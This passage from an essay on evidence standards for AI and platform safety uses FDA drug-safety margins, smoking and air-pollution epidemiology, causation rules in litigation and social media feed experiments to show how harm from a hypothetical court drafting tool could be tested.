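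When people can estimate p, C and H, the precautionary principle adds little to the decision rule, because a large H already lowers the threshold. The principle matters more when p is little better than a guess, as it is for most claims about AI and institutions. A default that favours caution then makes sense if little is lost by waiting and the harm would be hard to undo. It also gives the company a reason to gather evidence about p, which a default in the company's favour would not.

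### Why proving a negative is possible

A company with the burden of proof may object that nobody can prove a negative. The cardiologist Marc Pfeffer made a similar complaint about diabetes drugs, quoted in AJMC's *Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials Now a Mainstay of ADA Sessions*: "You can never, never really have enough safety data." The objection is correct if the company has to show that its product has no effect at all, because every study has a margin of error and a small enough effect could go undetected within it.

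The answer is a tolerance margin, the largest worsening that will still be accepted, fixed before the data are seen. The company then has to show only that any harm is smaller than the margin, and a study of finite size can do that. To rule out a relative risk of M, researchers need roughly

42 / (ln M)² events

across two groups of equal size, where an event is one instance of the harm and ln is the natural logarithm. This many events gives a product with no effect a 90 per cent chance of passing, which means that the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval falls below M. As M approaches 1, ln M approaches zero and the number of events grows without limit.

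The FDA applied this reasoning to diabetes drugs, and slides published with Chong's *Introductory Remarks* (2018) give the agency's calculations. The last column below applies the same numbers of events to a trial of a drafting tool in which researchers randomly choose which cases use the tool, assuming that higher courts overturn 1 per cent of judgments.

| Relative risk to rule out | Events needed | Highest estimate that passes | Patient-years, at 3 events per 100 a year | Judgments, if 1% are overturned |
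|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 1.32 | 2,933 | 8,800 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 4,067 | 12,200 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | 8,533 | 25,600 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 20,367 | 61,100 |
| 1.1 | 4,627 | 1.04 | 154,233 | 462,700 |

The number of events needed rises faster as the margin tightens. Lowering the margin from 1.8 to 1.3 takes five times as many events, and lowering it from 1.3 to 1.1 multiplies that number by nearly eight.

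The margin also changes what a given result means. In an example from the slides, 326 patients on a drug and 285 on the comparison treatment have a heart attack or similar event, which gives a relative risk of 1.14 with an interval from 0.98 to 1.33. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, so a company without the burden of proof could report "no evidence of harm". A company that had to rule out a relative risk of 1.3 or more would fail. But a drug with an estimate of 1.15 and an interval from 1.02 to 1.29 would pass, even though the trial had shown that it probably does some harm, because whoever set the margin agreed in advance to tolerate that much.

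### Two limits for diabetes drugs

Before 2008, FDA approved diabetes drugs mainly because they lowered blood sugar. The trials typically lasted about six months and often excluded people with heart disease, the leading cause of death among people with type 2 diabetes. In 2007, Nissen and Wolski pooled dozens of small trials of rosiglitazone, a drug on sale since 1999, and found signs of a harm that, if real, was visible only in aggregate. *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety* (Turner, 2020) reports their estimate as a 43 per cent increase in the odds of a heart attack, with an interval from 3 to 98 per cent.

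Many researchers criticised the analysis, but Congress opened an investigation, and FDA's advisers voted 14–2 in July 2008 for long-term heart safety trials, or equivalent evidence, for every new drug of this kind. FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), published that December, put the burden on the company and set two limits:

- **Before approval**, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for cardiovascular risk had to be below 1.8.
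- **After approval**, a company whose upper limit was still between 1.3 and 1.8 generally had to run a further trial to bring it below 1.3.

A company that got below 1.3 at the start generally needed no further trial. The document was formally a recommendation, but the FDA had legal power to require the later trial.

Using two limits lets patients get a drug sooner. Had the 1.3 limit applied from the start, companies would have had to collect 611 events before any patient could buy the drug. The 1.8 limit requires a fifth as many and screens out the most dangerous drugs, and companies can collect the rest of the evidence while patients are already benefiting. But some of those patients may take a drug that later fails the 1.3 limit. This is tolerable if the company can stop selling the drug and the added risk then disappears, and much less so if the damage would remain.

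The smaller study of the drafting tool estimated the relative risk of reversal at between 0.92 and 1.56. That range would have met the 1.8 limit, so under similar rules the company could release the tool on condition that it collected more data. Without that condition, the early limit would be far too lax.

FDA added safeguards against drugs meeting the limit without good evidence of safety. A committee had to judge whether each event counted without knowing which treatment the patient had received. Trials had to include older and sicker patients, who have more events and are likely to take the drug in practice. An estimated risk ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if its upper confidence limit was below 1.8, because the whole interval would lie well above 1.

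The choice of 1.3 was partly a judgement about values. According to FDA (2018), most of the advisers in 2008 considered an upper limit between 1.2 and 1.4 reasonable. Among patients who have three events per 100 people a year, a relative risk of 1.3 means 0.9 more events per 100, or 9,000 more a year for every million people treated. A drug that passes will usually do much less harm than that, but a limit that sounds tight can still allow a lot of harm when many people are exposed.

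### What the trials found and cost

By 2018, companies had completed trials of eight drugs under the guidance, and none had found an increase in the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. These trials provided far better evidence than earlier ones. FDA reported 621 relevant events in the later trial of alogliptin, compared with 18 in the original trials. Even if those 18 had been split evenly between two equal groups, the upper confidence limit on the risk ratio would have been about 2.5.

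Some of the drugs protected the heart. *More Than 7 Years of Hindsight* (Regier, Venkat and Close, 2016) reports that empagliflozin reduced the combined rate by 14 per cent and cardiovascular deaths by 38 per cent. Even a fairly small trial could show a benefit. *Incretin analogues as cardiovascular agents* describes a semaglutide trial of 3,297 patients that was designed only to rule out a relative risk of 1.8 but found one of 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.95.

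The trials also found harms outside the main measure. *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies* (Granger and Sharma, 2020) reports that saxagliptin raised the risk of heart failure by 27 per cent and canagliflozin almost doubled the risk of amputation. Both drugs met the 1.3 limit because neither harm counted towards it. A margin protects only against the harm it measures, so a tool that passed a test on reversals could still make judgments harder to understand.

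These trials were large and expensive. More than 160,000 patients enrolled in them within about a decade of the guidance, according to *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure*. *Registry-Based Pragmatic Trials in Heart Failure* puts the cost of one trial, with over 14,000 diabetic patients, at nearly $250 million. FDA had expected that companies could often meet the limits by pooling their ordinary trials, but in practice every new type of drug went through a dedicated trial. Regier and colleagues say that at least one large manufacturer left the field, and that the money and patients could have gone to comparing treatments or studying prevention.

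Taylor and Leslie point out in *Cardiovascular outcome trials of diabetes drugs* that many patients in the comparison groups had poorly controlled blood sugar for years, which may have put their eyes and kidneys at risk. Poor control also made the results harder to interpret, since a drug might have looked good only because the comparison group received worse treatment. Taylor and Leslie, who had both previously worked for drug companies, nevertheless thought the trials were worthwhile, mainly because they uncovered unexpected harms.

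### Why FDA replaced the limits

The case against rosiglitazone, which had prompted the guidance, had meanwhile weakened. After a re-examination of another trial of the drug, FDA lifted its prescribing restrictions in 2013 and dropped the remaining special measures in 2015. Turner argues that the original analysis misrepresented the drug's safety, but he is defending a position he took when he testified against that analysis in 2007.

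In October 2018, FDA asked its advisers whether every new diabetes drug should still have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk, even if nothing in its early trials suggested one. They voted 10–9 in favour. FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) record that most wanted to replace the two limits with something simpler, and many liked the idea of a single limit before approval, such as 1.5. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Impact of Regulatory Guidance on Evaluating Cardiovascular Risk of New Glucose-Lowering Therapies* reports that an expert group that met earlier in 2018 had preferred to keep only the 1.3 limit and run longer trials.

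In March 2020, FDA instead withdrew the guidance and issued a draft replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), on the grounds that none of the trials had found an increased risk of the heart problems they tested for. The draft calls for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug, including 500 people who take it for two years or more, and for minimum numbers of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. It sets no general limit on relative risk, but a company may still have to rule out a particular risk if there is a specific reason for concern. Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Drugs* reports that companies complained that even these requirements were too much.

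The change is consistent with the decision rule, since a run of reassuring trials lowers p for the next drug, though how far is less clear. If three in ten new drugs were harmful enough for a trial to detect, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of eight clean results in a row. The 2008 rule may also have improved the record by discouraging companies from developing riskier drugs. But FDA had other evidence, including further trials and knowledge of how the drugs work.

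Under the 2020 approach, the demanding tests begin only after someone notices a warning sign. That is reasonable for a type of drug that researchers have already studied in tens of thousands of patients. No comparable trials exist for chatbots and courts, where a slow rise in reversals could easily go unnoticed. A regulator starting now is closer to FDA's position in 2008, and has more reason to put the burden of proof on the company, which would have to meet a loose limit before release and a tighter one afterward.

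## Showing cause when no single case can be traced

The FDA could demand randomised trials because a drug company controls who receives a new drug. Researchers rarely have that control over an institution. They cannot order half of a country's judges to use a drafting tool for twenty years, and by the time anyone suspects that the tool is causing harm, most courts may already have bought it. They have to compare courts that used it with courts that did not, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Epidemiologists, who study disease in whole populations, have the same problem, and their work on smoking is the best-known example of solving it.

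### How Doll and Hill linked smoking to lung cancer

Yearly deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others suspected exhaust fumes, tarred roads or cigarettes. Examining a patient couldn't show whether smoking had caused the cancer, because non-smokers got it too. The pathologist Ernest Kennaway had already pointed to cigarettes because of statistical correlations, but according to *Medicine and the Public*, few people then accepted such reasoning as a medical explanation.

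*Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported a case-control study, in which researchers start with people who already have a disease and look back at their lives. Four hospital social workers interviewed 709 lung cancer patients in twenty London hospitals about their smoking. For each of these patients, they interviewed a patient without cancer of the same sex and similar age, usually in the same hospital.

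Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 other men. The odds of having smoked regularly were about 14 times as high among the men with lung cancer, though that figure depends heavily on the two non-smokers in that group. Among the men who smoked, 26 per cent of those with lung cancer had smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5 per cent of the others.

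Doll and Hill then looked for other explanations of the result. The interviewers nearly always knew who had lung cancer and might have questioned those patients harder. But 209 patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it, and these patients had reported smoking about as much as everyone else without the disease. Patients might have exaggerated their smoking because they blamed cigarettes for their coughs, but people with other chest diseases hadn't reported unusually heavy smoking. The cancer could not have caused the smoking, because the smoking had always started first. Doll and Hill also reported an awkward result, that patients who inhaled seemed to be at no greater risk than those who did not.

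*Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, said that the ideal study would compare how often smokers and non-smokers develop the disease. Doll and Hill started one in 1951 by asking British doctors about their smoking and then recording how they died. The doctors answered before they fell ill, so a diagnosis could not affect how they remembered their smoking. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005) reports on 34,439 of the men, followed for up to fifty years. Smoking was clearly unrelated to a group of 638 deaths from cancers that few people had linked to it, which makes it less likely that the smokers were simply unhealthier people.

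Two studies by the American Tobacco Company found no increase in deaths among its workers, who smoked heavily. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, a US government committee dismissed both studies in 1964 because the company had compared its workers with the general population, which includes people too ill to work, and had not recorded which workers smoked. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it compared the courts that could afford its tool with the average court.

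### Hill's nine considerations

In a 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*, Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. The table applies them to a drafting tool that people suspect of causing higher courts to overturn more judgments.

| Consideration | Question | Use for the drafting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How much higher is the rate among the exposed? | Limited, because each of an institution's many problems may add only a little |
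| Consistency | Do different researchers find it in different places? | Good, though a real effect may vary between legal systems |
| Specificity | Does it affect only certain people and outcomes? | Good if researchers predict in advance which cases it should not affect |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Very good |
| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | Good, though an institution may cope until it is nearly full |
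| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Limited, because people can invent one for almost any result |
| Coherence | Does it fit with other known facts? | Limited, because much less is known about courts than about lungs |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure reduce the harm? | Very good, unless the damage is permanent |
| Analogy | Has something similar caused similar harm? | Poor, because each side can choose its own precedent |

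The stronger an association is, the fewer hidden factors could explain it. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers. For some other trait to explain a tenfold difference completely, it would have to be at least ten times as common among smokers and raise the death rate at least tenfold. Hill thought a trait like that would be easy to find. But if courts with the tool have 1.1 times the usual rate of reversals, a fairly ordinary difference could explain it, such as having more newly appointed judges.

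Temporality matters for courts because those that buy a drafting tool may already be in trouble. A growing backlog is a good reason to buy one, so researchers need figures from well before the purchase.

Hill warned against relying too much on specificity, since milk once spread typhoid, tuberculosis and scarlet fever. But specificity was valuable evidence at a nickel refinery in South Wales, where only workers in the chemical processes had an excess of lung and nose cancers. A court could look for a similar pattern if it allowed the tool in civil cases and banned it in criminal ones. If reversals rose equally in both, the tool would probably not be the cause.

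People often call the list the "Bradford Hill criteria" and use it as a checklist. Hill called the items "viewpoints" and said that none was indispensable, and Lucas and McMichael, in *Association or causation*, quote a close colleague who described them as an "aid to thought". (Temporality is arguably an exception, since a cause can't come after its effect.)

It would be a mistake to judge an association by counting how many of Hill's items it satisfies. Suppose understaffing causes reversals, and the most understaffed courts also rely most on the tool. Reversals will be more common in courts with the tool, and most common in those that use it most. Researchers in other countries will find the same thing. It will seem plausible that tired judges approve bad drafts, and nothing known about courts will contradict it. The association satisfies strength, gradient, consistency, plausibility and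 coherence, but the tool has caused none of the reversals. A reviewer would do better to ask, as Hill did, whether any other explanation fits the facts equally well.

Hill also thought that the evidence needed for action should depend on how much would be lost by acting. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, but would want very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes. The threshold C / (C + H) expresses the same reasoning.

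### Six cities and a fight over the data

Air pollution is closer than smoking to the problem of institutions, because its effect on each person is much smaller. From the mid-1970s, Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. Douglas Dockery and colleagues reported the results in *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993). The death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, was 26 per cent higher (confidence interval 8 to 47 per cent) than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted.

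Earlier comparisons of cities had not directly adjusted for smoking. The Harvard researchers asked each participant about smoking, then adjusted for it and other risks. According to Monforton (2012), the difference between cities was 31 per cent before any adjustment, so the traits the researchers measured explained only a small part of it. They conceded that unmeasured traits might explain more.

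The study had 8,111 participants, but people in the same city breathed roughly the same air, so the researchers had only six places to compare. A company with 100,000 judgments from six courts has the same problem if each court uses the company's tool for every judgment or for none. A study for the American Cancer Society covered many more places, with 552,138 adults in 154 cities. It found a death rate 17 per cent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

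In 1997, EPA used both studies to justify the first national limits on fine particles, and the affected industries opposed them. *Prevailing winds* (2012), Harvard School of Public Health's own account, describes protesters from an industry-backed group standing on Capitol Hill in white lab coats with signs reading "Harvard, release the data!" Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality, but agreed to give the data to the Health Effects Institute, a research body funded half by EPA and half by makers of vehicles and engines.

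An independent team checked a sample of the original records and repeated the calculations. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) gives a relative risk of 1.28 for the six cities, where the original figure was 1.26, and 1.18 for the larger American Cancer Society study, where it was 1.17. The team then analysed the data in many other ways, most of which made little difference. But the association in the six cities shrank substantially, though it did not disappear, when the team allowed for the fall in pollution during the study. The association in the American Cancer Society study shrank when they allowed for sulphur dioxide, or for neighbouring cities tending to resemble each other. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

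The reanalysis dealt well with the suspicion that Harvard had miscounted or chosen a convenient method. It dealt less well with unmeasured traits, because it used the same people. A panel that reviewed the work said that no single epidemiological study can establish that air pollution causes deaths. An AI company with private records of how people use its product could copy the arrangement, ideally before a dispute begins. This would not satisfy everyone. John Graham, a Harvard risk analyst during the dispute, welcomed the handover but still thought in 2012 that the data should be public.

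Critics also objected to the size of the effect. Arnett (2010), in *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality*, published by a group that campaigns against regulation, called relative risks of 1.26 and 1.17 weak. They are weak, which makes it easier to suppose that an unmeasured factor explains them, but a weak association is not evidence of no effect. A study of male health professionals, *Particulate Matter Exposures, Mortality, and Cardiovascular Disease*, is a better reason for doubt because it found essentially no association with deaths from all causes. One possible explanation is that the participants were well educated, since the reanalysis had found a stronger association among people who had not finished high school.

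Evidence can justify a limit on pollution without settling how many lives the limit saves. Americans are still arguing about the size of the harm from fine particles. In January 2026, EPA said it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing them because the estimates were too uncertain (ABC News, *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution*, 2026). But in June, a federal appeals court rejected challenges to the agency's 2024 standard (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *PM2.5 NAAQS Quick Take*, 2026). The ruling leaves in place a cut in the permitted yearly average from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre (Environmental Health Project, *Court Ruling on Fine Particulate Matter*, 2026).

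### Why "more likely than not" would reject every claim

If an exposure does cause harm, the population attributable fraction measures how much. It is the share of all cases in a population that would not have occurred without the exposure. If p is the share of the population exposed and RR is the relative risk, the fraction is

p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

With half the population exposed and a relative risk of 1.1, this is 0.05 / 1.05, or about 4.8 per cent of all cases.

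An example with court judgments shows where the formula comes from. Suppose judges decide a million cases, half of them with a drafting tool. Higher courts overturn 1 per cent of the judgments written without the tool (5,000) and 1.1 per cent of those written with it (5,500), for a total of 10,500. Without the tool there would have been 10,000 reversals, and the extra 500 are 4.8 per cent of the total.

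Suppose one of the 5,500 litigants sues the company that made the tool. Only 500 of those reversals would not have happened without the tool, so the chance that it caused this one is 500 / 5,500, or about 9 per cent. Under simple assumptions, the formula for this chance is (RR − 1) / RR, where RR is the relative risk. The chance is about 9 per cent for every litigant, so a court that relied on this figure and asked whether the tool was "more likely than not" to blame would reject all 5,500 claims, although 500 of them were justified.

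The chance that an exposure caused a particular person's disease exceeds 50 per cent only when the relative risk is above 2, and some American courts have made this a rule. Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a post on a lawyer's blog, collects their decisions. One court, considering whether breast implants had caused disease, held that a relative risk of 1.24 was too close to 1 to deserve serious consideration as proof.

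Under this rule, a small difference in relative risk can make a large difference to compensation. At a relative risk of 1.9, a company pays nothing, although it caused 47 per cent of the exposed cases. At 2.1, it pays for all of them, although 48 per cent would have happened anyway. Smoking is well above the threshold. Among the British doctors, those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at 32 times the rate of non-smokers, so the chance that smoking caused any one of those deaths was about 97 per cent. The rule is least useful against a product that slightly raises the risk for very many people.

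One alternative is to pay each claimant in proportion to the chance that the tool harmed them. If each reversal cost a litigant £10,000, the company would pay about £909 to each of the 5,500, or £5 million in total, the same as fully compensating only the 500 whom the tool harmed. Most of the money would go to people the tool had not harmed, but the company would pay for the damage it did. A regulator can restrict the tool or tax its use without identifying who was harmed.

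The 9 per cent figure also assumes that the relative risk reflects only the tool. Even if it does, the figure may be too low. If the tool caused 600 reversals and prevented 100 others, the count would still rise by 500, but the tool would have caused nearly 11 per cent of the reversals in the exposed group. Evidence about a particular case can also change the figure for that case. If a reversed judgment cited a precedent that the tool had invented, the citation would explain the reversal without statistics.

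Lawyers disagree about harm that would have happened anyway but happens sooner because of an exposure. Suppose a tool makes every judge who uses it retire a year early. Every judge retires eventually, so the relative risk of retirement over a whole career is 1, even though the tool affected all of them. Editors of an influential summary of American injury law treat such cases as a reason not to rely on doubled risk. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that researchers can calculate relative risks for particular periods after exposure. That would work for the judges if someone had recorded when each one retired.

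### Small shifts in large populations

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person in it, which he called the prevention paradox. Similarly, a product can do a great deal of harm overall without much changing the life of a typical user.

Suppose 100 million people use a platform and their scores on a test of distress follow a bell curve. The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread, and about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. Doctors consider anyone more than two standard deviations above the average to need help, which is about 2.28 million people. If the platform raises everyone's score by 0.02 standard deviations, nobody will notice the change in themselves, but about 110,000 more people will be above the cut-off.

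Researchers could also easily miss a difference that small. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, they would need roughly 53,000 people in each of two groups. A company that compared 500 users with 500 non-users and found no significant difference would have learned almost nothing about whether a difference that small exists.

The 110,000 figure assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. If the platform instead left 99 per cent of users unaffected and raised the other 1 per cent by two standard deviations, the average would still rise by 0.02 standard deviations. But half of those million people would then be above the cut-off, up from about 23,000, an increase of about 477,000. A safety argument therefore needs more than the average, as with court waiting times.

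### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman, identified in court as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The trial judge refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube appealed the following week (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

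The jury decided that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming Kaley, which doesn't mean it was the only factor. Jurors can examine one person's history in far more detail than a survey of thousands can, and that detail can show that causation is much more likely in that person's case than for the average user. Meta responded that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". That is a fair caution against attributing a national trend to one app, but it doesn't show that the jury was wrong about Kaley.

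A verdict for either side could not show how many other users the platforms harmed. Kaley was not a random user, and the jury had no similar group of non-users to compare her with. Thousands of people have filed similar lawsuits, but even if they all won, researchers would still need to know how many users had the same problems for other reasons. The lawsuit was partly about features such as endless scrolling, because American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A study of total hours online could not show what one feature contributed.

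A New Mexico case, brought by state prosecutors, came closer to addressing harm across a population. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and set a penalty of $375 million, which Meta also said it would challenge. But a finding that a product harms children doesn't establish how many children it harms or how badly.

The scientific criticism mostly concerns how far to generalise. In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), the journalist Mike Masnick argues that social media does not appear to be inherently harmful to children and that broad restrictions would hurt many who benefit from it. He relies on Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious damage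 to their lives, but not for the vast majority. Researchers disagree about whether the term fits heavy social media use at all.

Nesi's view is compatible with the verdict, because Kaley could belong to the small group. The total harm could still be large, since 1 per cent of 100 million users is a million people. Masnick is right that the verdict doesn't justify treating every young user as an addict. But a safety argument based on most users being fine also needs a count of those who aren't and a decision about how many would be tolerable.

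### Combining methods with different biases

Every method described here has a weakness that a larger sample would not fix. Epidemiologists therefore combine methods with different biases, which they call triangulation. When studies with different biases reach the same answer, a bias in one of them is unlikely to explain the agreement.

Hill gave a good deal of weight to similar results "reached in quite different ways" and less to exact repetition. In his example, researchers test whether worry brings on ulcers by asking patients about recent domestic crises. They compare people having surgery for a perforated ulcer with people having surgery for a hernia. A man whose wife has just left him must go to hospital for a perforated ulcer but can postpone a hernia operation, so crises will seem to cause ulcers even if they don't. Repeating the study in the same way would give the same wrong answer.

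The evidence on smoking was more varied. By 1964, 29 studies that looked back at patients' lives and seven that followed people forward had found the link with lung cancer. Faulty memories could have distorted only the first kind. Laboratory workers had also found substances in smoke that caused cancer on animals' skin, which a smoker's personality could not explain. For air pollution, LAist's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* reports that heart and breathing problems dropped dramatically near a Pennsylvania coke plant after it closed. Closing a plant also changes jobs and traffic, but it doesn't suddenly change how long residents have smoked, which is one of the main worries when comparing cities.

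Researchers could combine at least three methods for the drafting tool. They could compare courts that use it with courts that do not, which will probably exaggerate the harm if struggling courts are more likely to buy it. They could compare judgments written while the tool was out of service with those written just before and after. This avoids differences between courts but probably understates the harm, because judges who have lost the habit of drafting will write worse judgments without the tool. They could also ask senior lawyers to assess anonymous judgments written with and without it, which measures quality directly but depends on the lawyers' taste. A randomised trial would be better than any of these methods if courts agreed to one, although experiments on platforms have shown that exposed users can affect the comparison group.

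The researchers should write down the likely direction of each bias before they see the results. If comparing courts gives a relative risk of 1.15 and the outages give 1.05, the true figure is probably between the two, provided the researchers were right that the first method overstates the harm and the second understates it. If both methods overstate the harm, their agreement is weak evidence of its size.

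Bias can even strengthen a company's case if it exaggerates the harm. Suppose the company has to rule out a relative risk of 1.2. A confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.17 supports the claim that the risk is below 1.2 if the comparison probably exaggerates the harm. A lower interval from the outages, such as 0.98 to 1.10, is weaker support because we can't tell how much harm the judges' loss of practice has hidden.

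## Testing effects that spread between users

A randomised trial avoids the main problem with comparing courts that bought a tool with courts that did not, because it assigns the tool at random. Social media companies routinely run such trials on their users, and academics have run several large ones to test whether the platforms affect politics. These trials are good at measuring what happens to one person who leaves a platform while everyone else stays. A safety argument about an institution usually has to cover what happens when nearly everyone uses a product, and the effect can be different in that case.

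### Paying people to leave Facebook

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020) reports that these users knew less about the news, but their opinions on policy became 0.10 standard deviations less polarised.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) reported a much larger version in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. They ran it with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms but could not block the results. They paid about a quarter of 19,857 Facebook users $150 each to stay off the site for the six weeks before the election. The rest got $25 each to stay off for only the first week, so the groups differed for the remaining five. They did the same with 15,585 Instagram users.

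This time polarisation on policy did not measurably change. The confidence intervals ruled out a change of more than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction for policy opinions and for people's belief that the election was legitimate. A reviewer could compare that 0.04 with a tolerance margin.

The results for affective polarisation, which is how much more people like their own party than the other one, are harder to interpret. It fell by 0.031 standard deviations among people who left Facebook, with an interval from 0.062 to almost zero. Other researchers estimate that it has grown in the United States by about 0.021 a year since 1978. At that rate, the fall over five weeks equals about eighteen months of growth, though the interval allows for anything from almost none to three years' worth. Allcott and colleagues call their estimate small beside the long-term trend, which is fair,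 since the trend adds up to nearly 0.9 by 2020.

Combining outcomes can hide effects that cancel out. Leaving Facebook lowered people's knowledge of recent news by 0.098 standard deviations and may have made them slightly better at rejecting false stories. A single index of knowledge combining these results showed no change distinguishable from chance.

The participants were also unusual. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, but fewer than 20,000 reached the main analysis, and all of them were willing to give up the site for $150. The researchers weighted this sample to resemble Facebook's users more closely, but could not learn how people who refused the money would have reacted.

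### Changing what people see

Many critics object less to the platforms than to the algorithms that choose which posts people see. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, wanted the company to go back to showing posts in chronological order. Reason's *Our news feeds ourselves* (2023) says this solution is "dogma" among many politicians and journalists, and that research increasingly casts doubt on it.

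*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment from that research. For three months around the 2020 election, the researchers gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less abuse. Their polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

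Guess and colleagues found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the algorithm was not in its usual state. Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed during the experiment to limit false claims of election fraud, and Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election.

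As a rough calculation, suppose the chronological feed contained 100 units of untrustworthy content and the algorithmic feed contained 59, or 41 per cent less. If the emergency changes had removed 24 per cent of what the algorithm would otherwise have shown, the algorithmic feed would normally have contained about 78 units, and the gap would have been 22 per cent. This probably overstates the correction, because the changes affected only part of the experiment, which began about six weeks before the election. But false stories about the election may have been multiplying at the time, in which case the changes removed more than 24 per cent.

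The finding about attitudes is also less informative than it looked. If Meta had temporarily improved its algorithm, the experiment compared a chronological feed with the improved version, and finding no difference between them is weak evidence about the ordinary algorithm. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. An AI company that updates its model every few weeks could easily have the same problem. It should freeze the comparison version during a trial, or at least publish a dated list of changes.

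Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find posts on X that were hostile to the other party or to democracy. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. According to Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, those who saw fewer of the posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points cooler.

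This is consistent with the result from Facebook. Switching to a chronological feed changed many things at once, and an increase in untrustworthy content could have offset the effect of a decrease in abuse. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of post. A company could use the same approach to find out which feature of its product causes the harm, though a ten-day trial can't show whether the effect lasts.

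### Switching on is not the reverse of switching off

X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The experiment tested the effect of turning the algorithm on for participants who had been using the chronological feed, and of turning it off for the rest.

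Turning the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Turning it off changed those views by only 0.02 standard deviations. That change could easily be chance, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a full reversal. Neither switch significantly affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

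Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed explain this. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists. They still saw the activists' posts after going back to a chronological feed, because that feed shows posts from the accounts they follow. Conservative accounts supplied 60 per cent more of the posts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in the feeds of people who had not.

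The two results may also differ because of who started on the chronological feed. Only 24 per cent of participants did, and users had to choose that feed for themselves. People who make that choice may react differently. The difference remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they concede that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could account for some of it.

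A company should not rely on a trial that withdraws its product from a few existing users and finds no change. On X, such a trial would have shown almost no political effect, even though introducing the algorithm had one. The X result also weakens any claim that withdrawing a product would reverse its harm. To measure the effect of introducing a product, researchers need people who have not used it yet, and they are easiest to find before launch.

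### Why a trial of individuals can get the sign wrong

All these experiments changed the experience of a few thousand people in a country where millions carried on as before, so they would miss most spillover, the effect of one person's exposure on people who were not exposed.

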